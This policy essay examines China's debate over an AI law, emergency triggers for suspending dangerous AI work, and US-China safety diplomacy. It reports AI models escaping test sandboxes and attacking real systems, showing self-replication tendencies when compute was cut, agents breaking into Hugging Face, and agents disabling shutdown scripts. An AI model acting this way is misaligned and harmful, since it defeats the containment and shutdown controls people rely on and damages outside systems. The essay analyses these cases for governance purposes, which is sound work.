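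In October 2026 four institutes associated with Zhejiang University added their own draft AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it with three questions: whether a company may train on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a language model's mistakes, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

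So a scholar can support an AI law as a way to have fewer rules. The *Science* article likewise called for simpler and more consistent regulation, possibly through a single law. But it also recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and more evidence from Chinese developers that their safeguards work. Combining light rules for most AI with stricter ones for a few models is probably the most realistic way for a Chinese statute to address extreme risks.

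### Zhou Hui's safety valve

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the cyber and information law office at CASS's Institute of Law, argues for early and comprehensive AI legislation in an essay that Concordia AI summarized in late 2025. He describes China's current AI rules as a mixture of lofty principles, sector-specific rules and low-ranking administrative regulations, which in his view leads to weak enforcement, poor coordination and doubt about who is in charge. He says AI's risks are systemic, so China cannot "develop first, regulate later". He wants a law that covers AI systems from design to retirement, promotes development, prevents risk, and stops AI from unduly enlarging the power of governments and companies. He adds that regulation would help China influence global rules.

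Zhou cites leading AI scientists who warn that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and proposes a legal "safety valve" for extreme risks. After the comprehensive law passed, the State Council would gain the authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies. Strict criteria would limit when it could use this power, to prevent abuse.

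His complaint about fragmented rules is convincing, but it has nothing to do with whether superintelligence is possible. Rejecting "develop first, regulate later" is sound for an irreversible loss of control, but less so for a copyright dispute, where a later rule can repair the damage.

If the danger is serious enough to justify halting a project, though, it is strange for Zhou to delay the power to halt it until China passes a comprehensive law, which officials have been studying since 2023. The legislature could grant that power in a short, separate law. Ji Weidong, a well-known legal theorist, already favors a narrower route for agents in *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* (2026), which calls for timely legislation specifically about them. Zhou could answer that the power to halt projects is useless without people who test models and report what they find, and that only a broad law would create those roles.

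It is also doubtful whether the Chinese state needs the authority. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies without an AI law. But ordering a private developer to stop training a model is a bigger step than restricting software in the state's own organizations, and no ministry is clearly responsible for giving such an order. A statute would settle who may give it. The statute would also limit the order, which matters because *anquan* can cover political discussion as well as pathogens.

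### Whether anyone can write the trigger

Zhou's criteria would have to identify a dangerous project before it did any damage, even though nobody has seen the kind of disaster it might cause.

The simplest trigger is a set level of harm. James Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say matches the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Officials are used to such numbers, and the trigger would help them organize a rescue, but it would come too late to prevent the harm by suspending development.

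Lawmakers could instead make a model's behavior the trigger. The State Council could act whenever a model broke out of its test environment and entered an outside system without permission, which engineers can verify from logs. Hu Naying (2026), in *AI越界警示*, an October article for Xinhua, reports that CAICT reproduced this behavior. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, writes that such incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control, but a strict reading of the trigger would still have stopped work on those models. The scientists disagree about whether it should have, and drafting the clause more carefully won't resolve that disagreement.

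Capability tests have the same problem. Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 language models into situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as cuts to their computing resources. According to Concordia AI, more than half showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication". A legal trigger set at that level would have caught at least eleven models, none of which has caused a catastrophe. If lawmakers set the trigger much higher, for example at a model that has copied itself onto machines its developer can't reach, they might learn of the danger too late to suspend anything.

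Regulators in other fields write triggers for rare disasters. A reactor's operators shut it down at a given pressure because engineers know what pressure does to the vessel. Comparable knowledge of how a warning sign leads to disaster is missing for AI. This suggests putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the World Internet Conference report proposes for superintelligence. A project would stop unless the developer could make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use in its setting. Aviation and nuclear power work this way. The law would not need to describe the catastrophe in advance, though someone competent would still have to judge the developer's argument.

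Lawmakers can write triggers, but they will either go off too often or miss something. The sensible response is to limit the harm from false alarms. A confirmed escape could automatically lead to a hold of a few weeks while inspectors examine the system, and only stronger evidence would justify a longer stop. Z.ai voluntarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and stayed in business. Unlike a blanket ban, Zhou's version, which is temporary and aimed at specific technologies, would allow for a scheme like this.

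To use the power of suspension Zhou proposes, the State Council would also have to know what is going on inside laboratories, and under the present exemptions it might not. Hu's recommendations would help by extending risk management to research and testing, grading models by capability and potential harm, assigning responsibility for high-risk training and tests, and requiring independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. Hu doesn't ask for a power of suspension, but Zhou's would be of little use without duties like these. Notably, Hu is an official of the institute that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority a year earlier.

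### The case against legislating now

In April 2026, two articles in state media opposed a unified AI law. One argued, in Concordia AI's translation, that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Chen (2026) raises the same worry in the title of *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*, a law article that describes AI legislation as a "thrilling leap". Yao Xu of Fudan University observes that the wider effects of many new things take about ten years to become visible. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), he proposes legislating by "moving fast in small steps".

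This objection is strong against detailed rules but much weaker against a reserved power. A statute from early 2025 that listed the approved tests for hacking ability would have been useless by the summer of 2026. A clause that lets the State Council suspend a dangerous project can stay the same for decades while officials revise the criteria for applying it, as they already revise standards. Chen Kun's short basic law relies on the same division of labor.

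Others think existing law can cope. Their best evidence is the Supreme People's Court's guidance, since judges dealt with voice cloning without a new statute. Wu Zeng's "small incision" laws reflect a similar preference for addressing problems that people already face. But liability makes a company pay after the damage. This threat can discourage carelessness only up to a point, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. A catastrophe would cost far more than that, so a developer has no financial reason to care whether damage that would bankrupt it is large or enormous.

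A third complaint is about "pan-securitization" (泛安全化), the habit of treating every question as one of security. In *人工智能立法*, a comparison with the EU's AI Act, the Chongqing legal scholars Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) warn against this habit and its effect on innovation. They propose setting clear safety bottom lines, which is compatible with a narrow rule on extreme risks. If such a rule defined exactly what is forbidden, it could make officials less inclined to invoke security elsewhere.

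The critics who do mention loss of control question how much weight it should carry. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that "risk anxiety" has come to dominate. In its account, people fear algorithmic discrimination, lost jobs and eventual rule by AI, and they demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation as if all these dangers arrived together. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between what AI can do (能) and its intelligence (智), and proposes that the law fit both to the task. This is a good corrective to long lists of risks. But people who worry about loss of control describe a similar mismatch, in which a system's power to act has outgrown its judgment, so the theory could support the rules that the essay considers overanxious.

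Zheng Youde, a law professor, gives the most careful version of the argument in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), written for Yicai after the summer's break-ins. He separates a fact, a judgment of risk and a policy choice that the public debate mixes. The fact is that models escaped isolation in tests. The judgment is whether they would do so in ordinary use and how much damage would follow. The choice is whether to pause research. He concludes that individual incidents under test conditions can't justify pausing all research and use, and that officials should tighten control over behavior that has already appeared and keep investigating unproven risks.

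Zheng also wants them to weigh the cost of restriction, and cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises global output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040. That figure assumes supportive policies and covers AI use across the whole economy. Delaying one frontier model for a month would cost a tiny part of it. His argument therefore counts against a general pause, which Zhou Hui never proposed, but barely weakens the case for the safety valve.

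Most Chinese legal scholarship on an AI law seems to avoid the question of extreme risks by discussing other problems, though none of these writers dismisses such risks as pure conjecture. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues for a dedicated law with trust as its purpose, citing crises of trust over opaque algorithms and the abuse of data. Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, a report from Wuhan and Xinjiang universities, lead with data security, biased algorithms and liability. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, who edited the 2024 symposium *人工智能法*, thought that most academics already favored faster legislation and that the serious disagreements were over its goals, structure and specific rules.

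Opponents of an AI law mostly object to rigidity and cost, and most supporters have ordinary harms in mind. Foreign readers can easily mistake this for a dispute between people who fear catastrophe and people who don't. Zhou Hui himself concedes that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

### Agile governance

Xue Lan has the most influential answer to the problem of rigidity. Xue, Jia and Zhao argue in a *Chinese Public Administration* article that bureaucratic regulators have built-in limits when a technology changes quickly. They propose sorting AI risks by type and matching each type to a suitable tool. James Zhang and colleagues credit the article with laying the intellectual foundation for China's "classified and graded" regulation. The State Council has since promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" in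 a white paper on national security.

Agile governance has moved faster than the AI law, which still has no official draft after three years of work. The industry ministry first warned about OpenClaw through its vulnerability database on February 5, 2026. CNCERT followed in mid-March with warnings about hidden instructions and malicious plugins, and TC260 drafted a practice guide. In May, about three months after the first warning, the CAC and other agencies issued their guidelines on agents.

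The method also works well where officials can experiment on a small scale. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for autonomous driving and for AI in finance began as local pilot projects and grew into national standards. If a robotaxi pilot goes badly, the city suspends it and other cities learn from the failure.

But agile governance, like TC260's sandboxes, works only for mistakes that people can correct, such as OpenClaw's. Xue seems to be aware of this limit. In September 2024 he signed a statement with Andrew Yao and others that called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", which would seem unnecessary if he expected light rules to catch up in time.

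Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University propose one way to combine the approaches for open-weight models. Concordia AI reports that they see no urgent need to regulate such models but think a jump in capability could change that quickly. They therefore want a permanent assessment center now, with experts from industry, safety research and government, and three tiers of risk based on how capable a model is and how far it could spread. Strict rules could wait, but the people who would decide when they are needed would already be at work. The same reasoning applies to Zhou's safety valve, because a suspension order can be issued in an afternoon but competent inspectors take years to train.

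### Emergency planning without a new law

China already has a system for rare disasters. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, the revised National Emergency Response Plan put "artificial intelligence security" on a list of subjects for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The plan is mainly an instruction to government bodies and creates no test that developers must pass, but it means officials can prepare for an AI disaster without first agreeing on how likely one is.

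In September 2025, TC260 applied the four phases to generative AI in practice guidelines it had first drafted nine months earlier. Providers are to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and notify regulators of significant incidents. They grade an incident by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The most serious of the four levels includes large-scale false information that threatens national security, and the next includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. To contain an incident, providers can suspend the service or retrain the model.

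The guidelines are voluntary and deal mostly with harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems. Concordia AI found brief references in them to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. A provider that followed every step would still have no plan for an agent that disabled its own shutdown script, though it would have an on-call team and the regulator's contact details, which are useful in almost any emergency. Regulators have also clarified when infrastructure operators must report incidents, as Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes, and those rules would presumably cover a break-in by an AI agent as they would any other.

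In October 2025, James Zhang and colleagues first proposed filling the gap with frontier safety policies, and they published the final version in 2026. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to taking certain precautions if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. For example, it might promise that once a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, only a vetted group will get access. Because the commitment is an "if-then" statement, it can also be signed by a skeptic who is sure that no model will ever reach the threshold and so expects never to have to take the precautions.

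They fit the policies into the first two phases, counting written thresholds and precautions as preparedness and regular testing against the thresholds as early warning. For the response phase, they suggest cutting off access to the dangerous model and, if it has begun to copy itself, blocking its access to the hardware it needs. Companies that rent out computing power would watch for signs of copying. Afterward, developers would investigate without assigning blame, so that staff would have no reason to hide what went wrong.

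This plan is more practical than the safety valve, and for loss of control it improves on the existing guidelines because it has developers look for the ability before an incident. It also borrows from texts that other governments have tested politically. The EU's code of practice, for instance, comes about as close as anyone has to writing a rule for an unprecedented event, since it has developers define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached.

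The proposal does need some binding rule, however. It would have regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain a safety policy. The CAC could perhaps do this by extending the measures on generative AI, which would be far quicker than passing a law. Leaving it to the companies would be risky. In February 2026 Anthropic, which published the first such policy, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. In China, a survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen developers had published any results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the results, so an emergency planner outside the company can't tell how close its models are to any threshold.

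## The suspicion that foreign warnings are meant to slow China down

Much of the evidence about AI agents breaking out of tests comes from American companies that compete with Chinese ones. This gives Chinese readers a reason to distrust it even if they don't consider the danger speculative, because the people who warn of catastrophe may profit from the warning. Several prominent Chinese commentators made this charge in September 2026 while still considering AI extremely dangerous.

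### Who profits from a warning

The simplest version of the charge is that AI companies are protecting their commercial interests. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, says Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models. Xiao argues that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to restrict Chinese access to American technology to protect his own advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, adds that a company gains from describing AI as decisive for the future of civilization. In Liu's view, this makes the company look like "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology firm, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

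Hu Zhe had made a similar case in June, in *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (Huxiu, 2026). Anthropic had just warned that AI might be building its own successors within two years, and had proposed that countries jointly pause frontier research, with verification. Hu Zhe called this fear marketing, pointing out that the warning was written mainly by policy staff rather than engineers, and that the company had just reached a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company growing this fast is nearly always raising money. But Liu's point about incentives is sound, and some American investors make it too.

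Other critics think the warnings help Washington justify export controls. The Global Times editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (July 2026) argues that Americans who see frontier AI as a kind of nuclear weapon conclude that their country must stay ahead at all costs. It blames this thinking for the controls on advanced chips and for growing hostility to open-source models. Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2026) give an example in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*. The American government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. The order supports the suspicion about Washington, but it also hurt Anthropic's business, so the company and the government don't always want the same thing.

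The controls also predate the warnings. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, traces the campaign against Chinese technology to the first Trump administration, which put Huawei on a trade blacklist. That decision did not depend on fears of human extinction. Such fears may have given Washington another argument for chip controls, but it would probably have imposed them anyway.

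A third version of the charge is about who writes the rules. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, the essay published by Tsinghua's CISS that contrasts AI with climate change, Dong Ting (2025) is puzzled that countries sign declarations about an existential threat and then go back to competing. Dong's explanation is that countries also compete to define AI risk, because whoever defines it gains influence over markets and regulations. American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to discuss ethics, where it can build on its experience with data protection. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong finds the same habit among professions, with computer scientists warning of technical catastrophe and economists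 of upheaval in the labor market.

But if every definition of risk serves somebody, that can't be evidence that a particular one is wrong. Dong accepts this, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and wants technical research and contingency plans however people define the risk. A simpler answer to Dong's puzzle is that countries can agree about a danger and still compete. The essay describes the dangers of nuclear weapons as stark and objective, yet the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them.

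### The pacing proposal and the replies

Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12, 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could soon lead to human extinction. He wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. According to Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he proposed that companies first accept outside safety evaluations. Leading companies in democracies would then agree on common standards, and finally governments with different political systems would coordinate. The French broadcaster RFI reported that he compared the talks he wanted with China to Cold War strategic arms negotiations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support.

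The same essay said Washington should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It also called for a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

Amodei links the two requests. He wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead over China. If American companies were, hypothetically, six months ahead, they could delay by at most six months. If chip controls stretched the lead to eighteen months, they could delay by up to eighteen. He wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". From Beijing, this looks like a plan to slow China first by force and later by agreement.

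*Global Times*, a state-backed nationalist tabloid, responded the next day with a short commentary headlined, in translation, "Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". *Beijing Daily* republished the Chinese text that afternoon. The commentary says Amodei wants to choke China first and then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. It claims his real aim is to hold back Chinese AI through technical barriers and a monopoly on rules, preserving American dominance and keeping China out of global governance.

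Before criticizing Amodei, the commentary acknowledges that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and a crisis of technology getting out of control, and that these are problems for all of humanity. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a news agency report in The Straits Times, leaves out this concession but quotes the commentary's claim that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The commentary doesn't explain how, beyond saying that China is too large a part of the AI ecosystem to leave out.

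The official responses came on Monday, September 14. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* names foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as the speaker. He said AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet days later. Guo was criticizing how Amodei had raised the subject, and did not say in the reported remarks that AI was safe.

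The commerce ministry went further and called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan objects that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The objection is fair, because Trump rejected the slowdown almost at once and said that "whoever wins AI wins". But his rejection can't have reassured anyone in Beijing, because Washington already restricts chip sales to China, as Amodei wanted, and had now turned down the part of his plan that would restrain American companies.

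On the same Monday, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which says AI is already speeding up its own development. The framework almost certainly wasn't a reply to Amodei, because two days is far too short to draft it. Chinese officials thus complained of fearmongering on the same day they published a warning about much the same danger. "There is more common ground than people might assume," the researcher Gabriel Wagner said of Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International.

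### Chen Yixin and the danger from abroad

State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on September 13. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, describes it as a rare official article that lists six dangers of AI. Chen wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for much stronger AI security.

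Chen accepts the American companies' claims about their models' power, at least for hacking. He worries about who controls the models. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, and Chinese power companies and banks would have trouble preparing for an attack by a model they can't examine. He had some reason to worry, because Science and Technology Daily (2026), a state newspaper, had cited a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Chen had also written in April about military AI as a front in the rivalry between great powers.

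Chen worries that a hostile government could use a model that works exactly as intended, while Amodei's main fear is that nobody will be able to control the model at all. The remedies can conflict. China could protect itself against American hackers by building equally capable models as fast as possible, but this would intensify the race that makes loss of control more likely.

China's open-weight models offer a partial solution because defenders can adapt them freely. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. The Global Times commentary contains no support this strong for the claim that excluding China makes AI riskier. But Chinese models can also cause problems, as when Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox.

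In a September 13 column, Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that American AI was slipping out of control because it was an enormous brain without a body. In his view, the United States did not have enough electricity, factories and practical uses for it, and an AI with nothing useful to do would make trouble. He argued that Chinese AI, by contrast, was growing up healthily inside banks, hospitals and power grids. The comparison doesn't show that a busy agent is more obedient than an idle one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an assigned task, and an agent that goes wrong inside a power grid can do more damage than one in a laboratory.

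Chinese companies also sell protection against the dangers they describe. In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos the AI era's "cyber nuclear weapon" and then promoted his own company's defenses, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). An intelligence minister like Chen also has an interest in warning of foreign threats, which justify his ministry's budget and powers. Self-interest alone doesn't make a warning false, whether it comes from Chen, Zhou or abroad.

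### Whether a self-interested warning can be true

A warning may be correct even if the person giving it benefits from it, so it is useful to compare it with the views of people who don't benefit. For AI, some of those views come from China. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met foreign scientists in London and signed a statement on attacks that use AI. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, the statement warns that people outside governments, with limited technical skill, might gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Neither man has an obvious reason to help Anthropic sell shares or Washington block chips. Their statement covers cyberattacks and biological misuse, which are only part of what Amodei warns about. The nearest Chinese equivalent on AI that improves itself is TC260's new framework.

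Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can study the Hugging Face break-in through the victim's account as well as OpenAI's. But in Hu Xijin's retelling, Amodei forecasts that swarms of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. That forecast depends largely on Amodei's own judgment and on models that few outsiders have seen, so Chinese readers are entitled to discount it. His case for chip controls deserves even more suspicion, because it serves his company directly and doesn't follow from the danger. Someone can accept everything he says about runaway AI and still think that blocking chips will make China less willing to cooperate. The claim that a longer American lead means more safety is also harder to believe because Trump has shown no wish to use the lead to make AI safer.

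Critics also ask why the companies don't stop. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down by themselves. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his specialized programming within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would replace him even if he held back. Liu didn't intend this as an answer to Sacks, but it shows that someone can sincerely believe AI threatens his career and still help build it. Anthropic's staff can be sincere about the dangers they describe in the same way.

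Liu Shengyu also sees danger in AI. He dreads a world in which a few companies keep the best models for a tiny minority, and he compares Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Li Yan of the think tank CICIR makes the argument more calmly in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026). Li takes the model's abilities seriously and worries that so much power in the hands of a few technology giants could intensify rivalry between states.

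Several Chinese critics combine the two views. Hu Xijin (2026), in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, believes that Amodei wants both to remove the risk and to build a cage for Chinese AI. He adds that nearly everyone he knows who uses the agent OpenClaw installs it on a separate computer, for fear that it will steal their bank passwords. Liu Shaoshan explained how talk of danger raises valuations, but then warned that people should take long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian had already argued, in a CISS collection from June, that China and the United States should cooperate on AI safety.

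The commentator She Zongming finds the fear of superintelligence well founded but does not think Dario Amodei is fit to be the referee. *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, published by DoNews, compares AI to a secret manual in a martial arts novel. Fighters kill each other over the manual until one master, Wang Chongyang, wins it, seals it away and forbids even his own students to practice from it. She Zongming thinks a referee must earn everyone's respect and make no money from the technology, and Amodei sells access to his company's models.

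Irene Zhang argues that many Chinese analysts overlook a simpler explanation, that Amodei means what he says. When she told a Chinese conferencegoer that Amodei believes in democracy, expects AI to bring enormous power, and so wants democracies to have it first, the man asked whether there was really nothing else. One conversation can't show how a whole profession thinks, but her point is useful because a sincere belief in American leadership would lead to the same demand for chip controls as a commercial motive. The controls would hurt Chinese companies equally in either case.

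Chinese commentators don't automatically distrust Amodei either. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a Chinese article that called him "gentle and elegant" while discussing an earlier essay of his that presented the Communist Party as an existential threat. In April, several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Bernie Sanders's fears of extinction and his idea of a treaty. Anthropic was already lobbying for chip controls when the article about Amodei appeared, so that lobbying alone doesn't explain the anger in September. A policy paper from May probably contributed. It described a future in which the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates rule-making. Xi and Trump had agreed that month to hold government talks on AI, and Liang and Hu's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the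 paper's timing inexplicable.

### The American version of the suspicion

Many Americans distrust Chinese statements about safety for similar reasons. Amodei warns in his essay that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States limited its own AI because it believed China would do the same, and China then didn't. He therefore wants strict verification in any agreement. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the prevailing assumption in the United States is that cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible, and that Americans often see China itself as the safety threat.

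American companies can profit from this fear too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China's ambitions while pressing for more military spending on AI, and won several large government contracts. But China may still be a serious military competitor, just as AI may still be dangerous when Anthropic warns about it.

An American looking for evidence that Chinese safety talk is a tactic could cite Dong's remark that the phrase "global public good" challenges Western dominance, or the English edition of Framework 3.0, which Thorbecke thinks TC260 clearly aimed at Western readers. Engineers can still test whether models disable their shutdown scripts, and TC260's reason for mentioning this won't affect the result. A promise to slow down is harder to check because outsiders would need to see what a country's laboratories are training.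 Thorbecke observes that China and the United States can see little of the risks in what the other is building.

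## What the dispute means for international talks on AI safety

Talks could help China and the United States learn more about the risks of the AI systems the other is building, but negotiators first have to agree on which dangers to discuss. So far, scientists and advisers have openly discussed the most extreme risks, such as losing control of AI, but they have the least power to make binding commitments. Officials mostly keep to hacking, weapons and accidents.

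| Channel | Who takes part | Misuse and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Stopping AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists, policy advisers, a few developers | Yes | Yes | Red lines on what systems may do |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and institutes | Yes | Yes, as a research problem | No |
| US-China government talks | Diplomats and security officials in 2024, mainly trade and finance officials in 2026 | Yes, the main subject in 2026 | General calls for human control | No |
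| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | Not among the goals announced in 2025 | Not among those goals | No |
| 2025 World Internet Conference proposal | Experts, at an official forum | Yes | Yes | Yes, including halting deployment |

### What the scientists agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada, along with policy advisers and people from industry. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it could cross the other four lines. The list includes both cyberattacks, which nearly everyone in the Chinese debate takes seriously, and self-improvement,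 which many consider remote, and the signatories did not have to rank them.

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a statement from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The signatories called for safety assurances from frontier developers, commitments to verifiable global red lines for AI behavior, and research on systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. TC260 made a similar change fourteen months later, in version 3.0 of its framework.

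The statement that Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed in London in April 2026 dealt with AI-assisted attacks, including hacking by people outside governments. A month later, Trump and Xi agreed to talks on AI, and the American side said its main concern was much the same subject.

Singapore runs a broader exchange. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the conclusions of a meeting there in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann sort research priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect it is being tested. For child safety, they find the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle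 is getting developers to adopt it.

Present and extreme risks can both appear on this list because agreeing on research priorities, as Casper and Mindermann argue, puts participants at little or no competitive disadvantage. But a research agenda can't give developers stronger incentives to use safety methods. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that better methods won't be enough without those incentives, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

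### Whom the Chinese signatories represent

The same few people from Chinese organizations keep taking part in these talks. Five of the fourteen members of the Singapore steering committee work at such organizations: Yao, Xue, Zhang Yaqin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI. Yao, Xue and Tse had signed the Shanghai statement, and Zhang had signed the London one. Concordia AI therefore reports on meetings that it also takes part in, which is a reason for caution about its finding of a "growing consensus" among leading experts.

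The wider list of Singapore contributors is more varied. It includes employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and two people from CAICT, the institute that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. One of the two, Hu Naying, later called for independent testing of highly autonomous models. But all contributors took part as individuals, and none are from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make some of China's most capable open-weight models.

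The surveys suggest that these scientists worry far more than students at elite universities, but perhaps not much more than other experts. Most of the experts surveyed still wanted strong AI built, so signing a statement about AI's dangers doesn't imply support for halting its development.

These scientists' access to officials matters more than their number. During the week of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission praised Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law at the conference and confirmed publicly that CnAISDA had government support. Foreign governments can learn from this circle which ideas Chinese officials are hearing, but not which ones Beijing will accept.

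### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one.

McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts to Geneva to outline the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he knows the subject well but is judging his own side's diplomacy. Asia Society spreads the blame more evenly, finding that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". It says that generalists staffed the channel and that it did not survive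 the change of administration in Washington. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the exchange constructive and says a second round was never put on the agenda after Trump took office.

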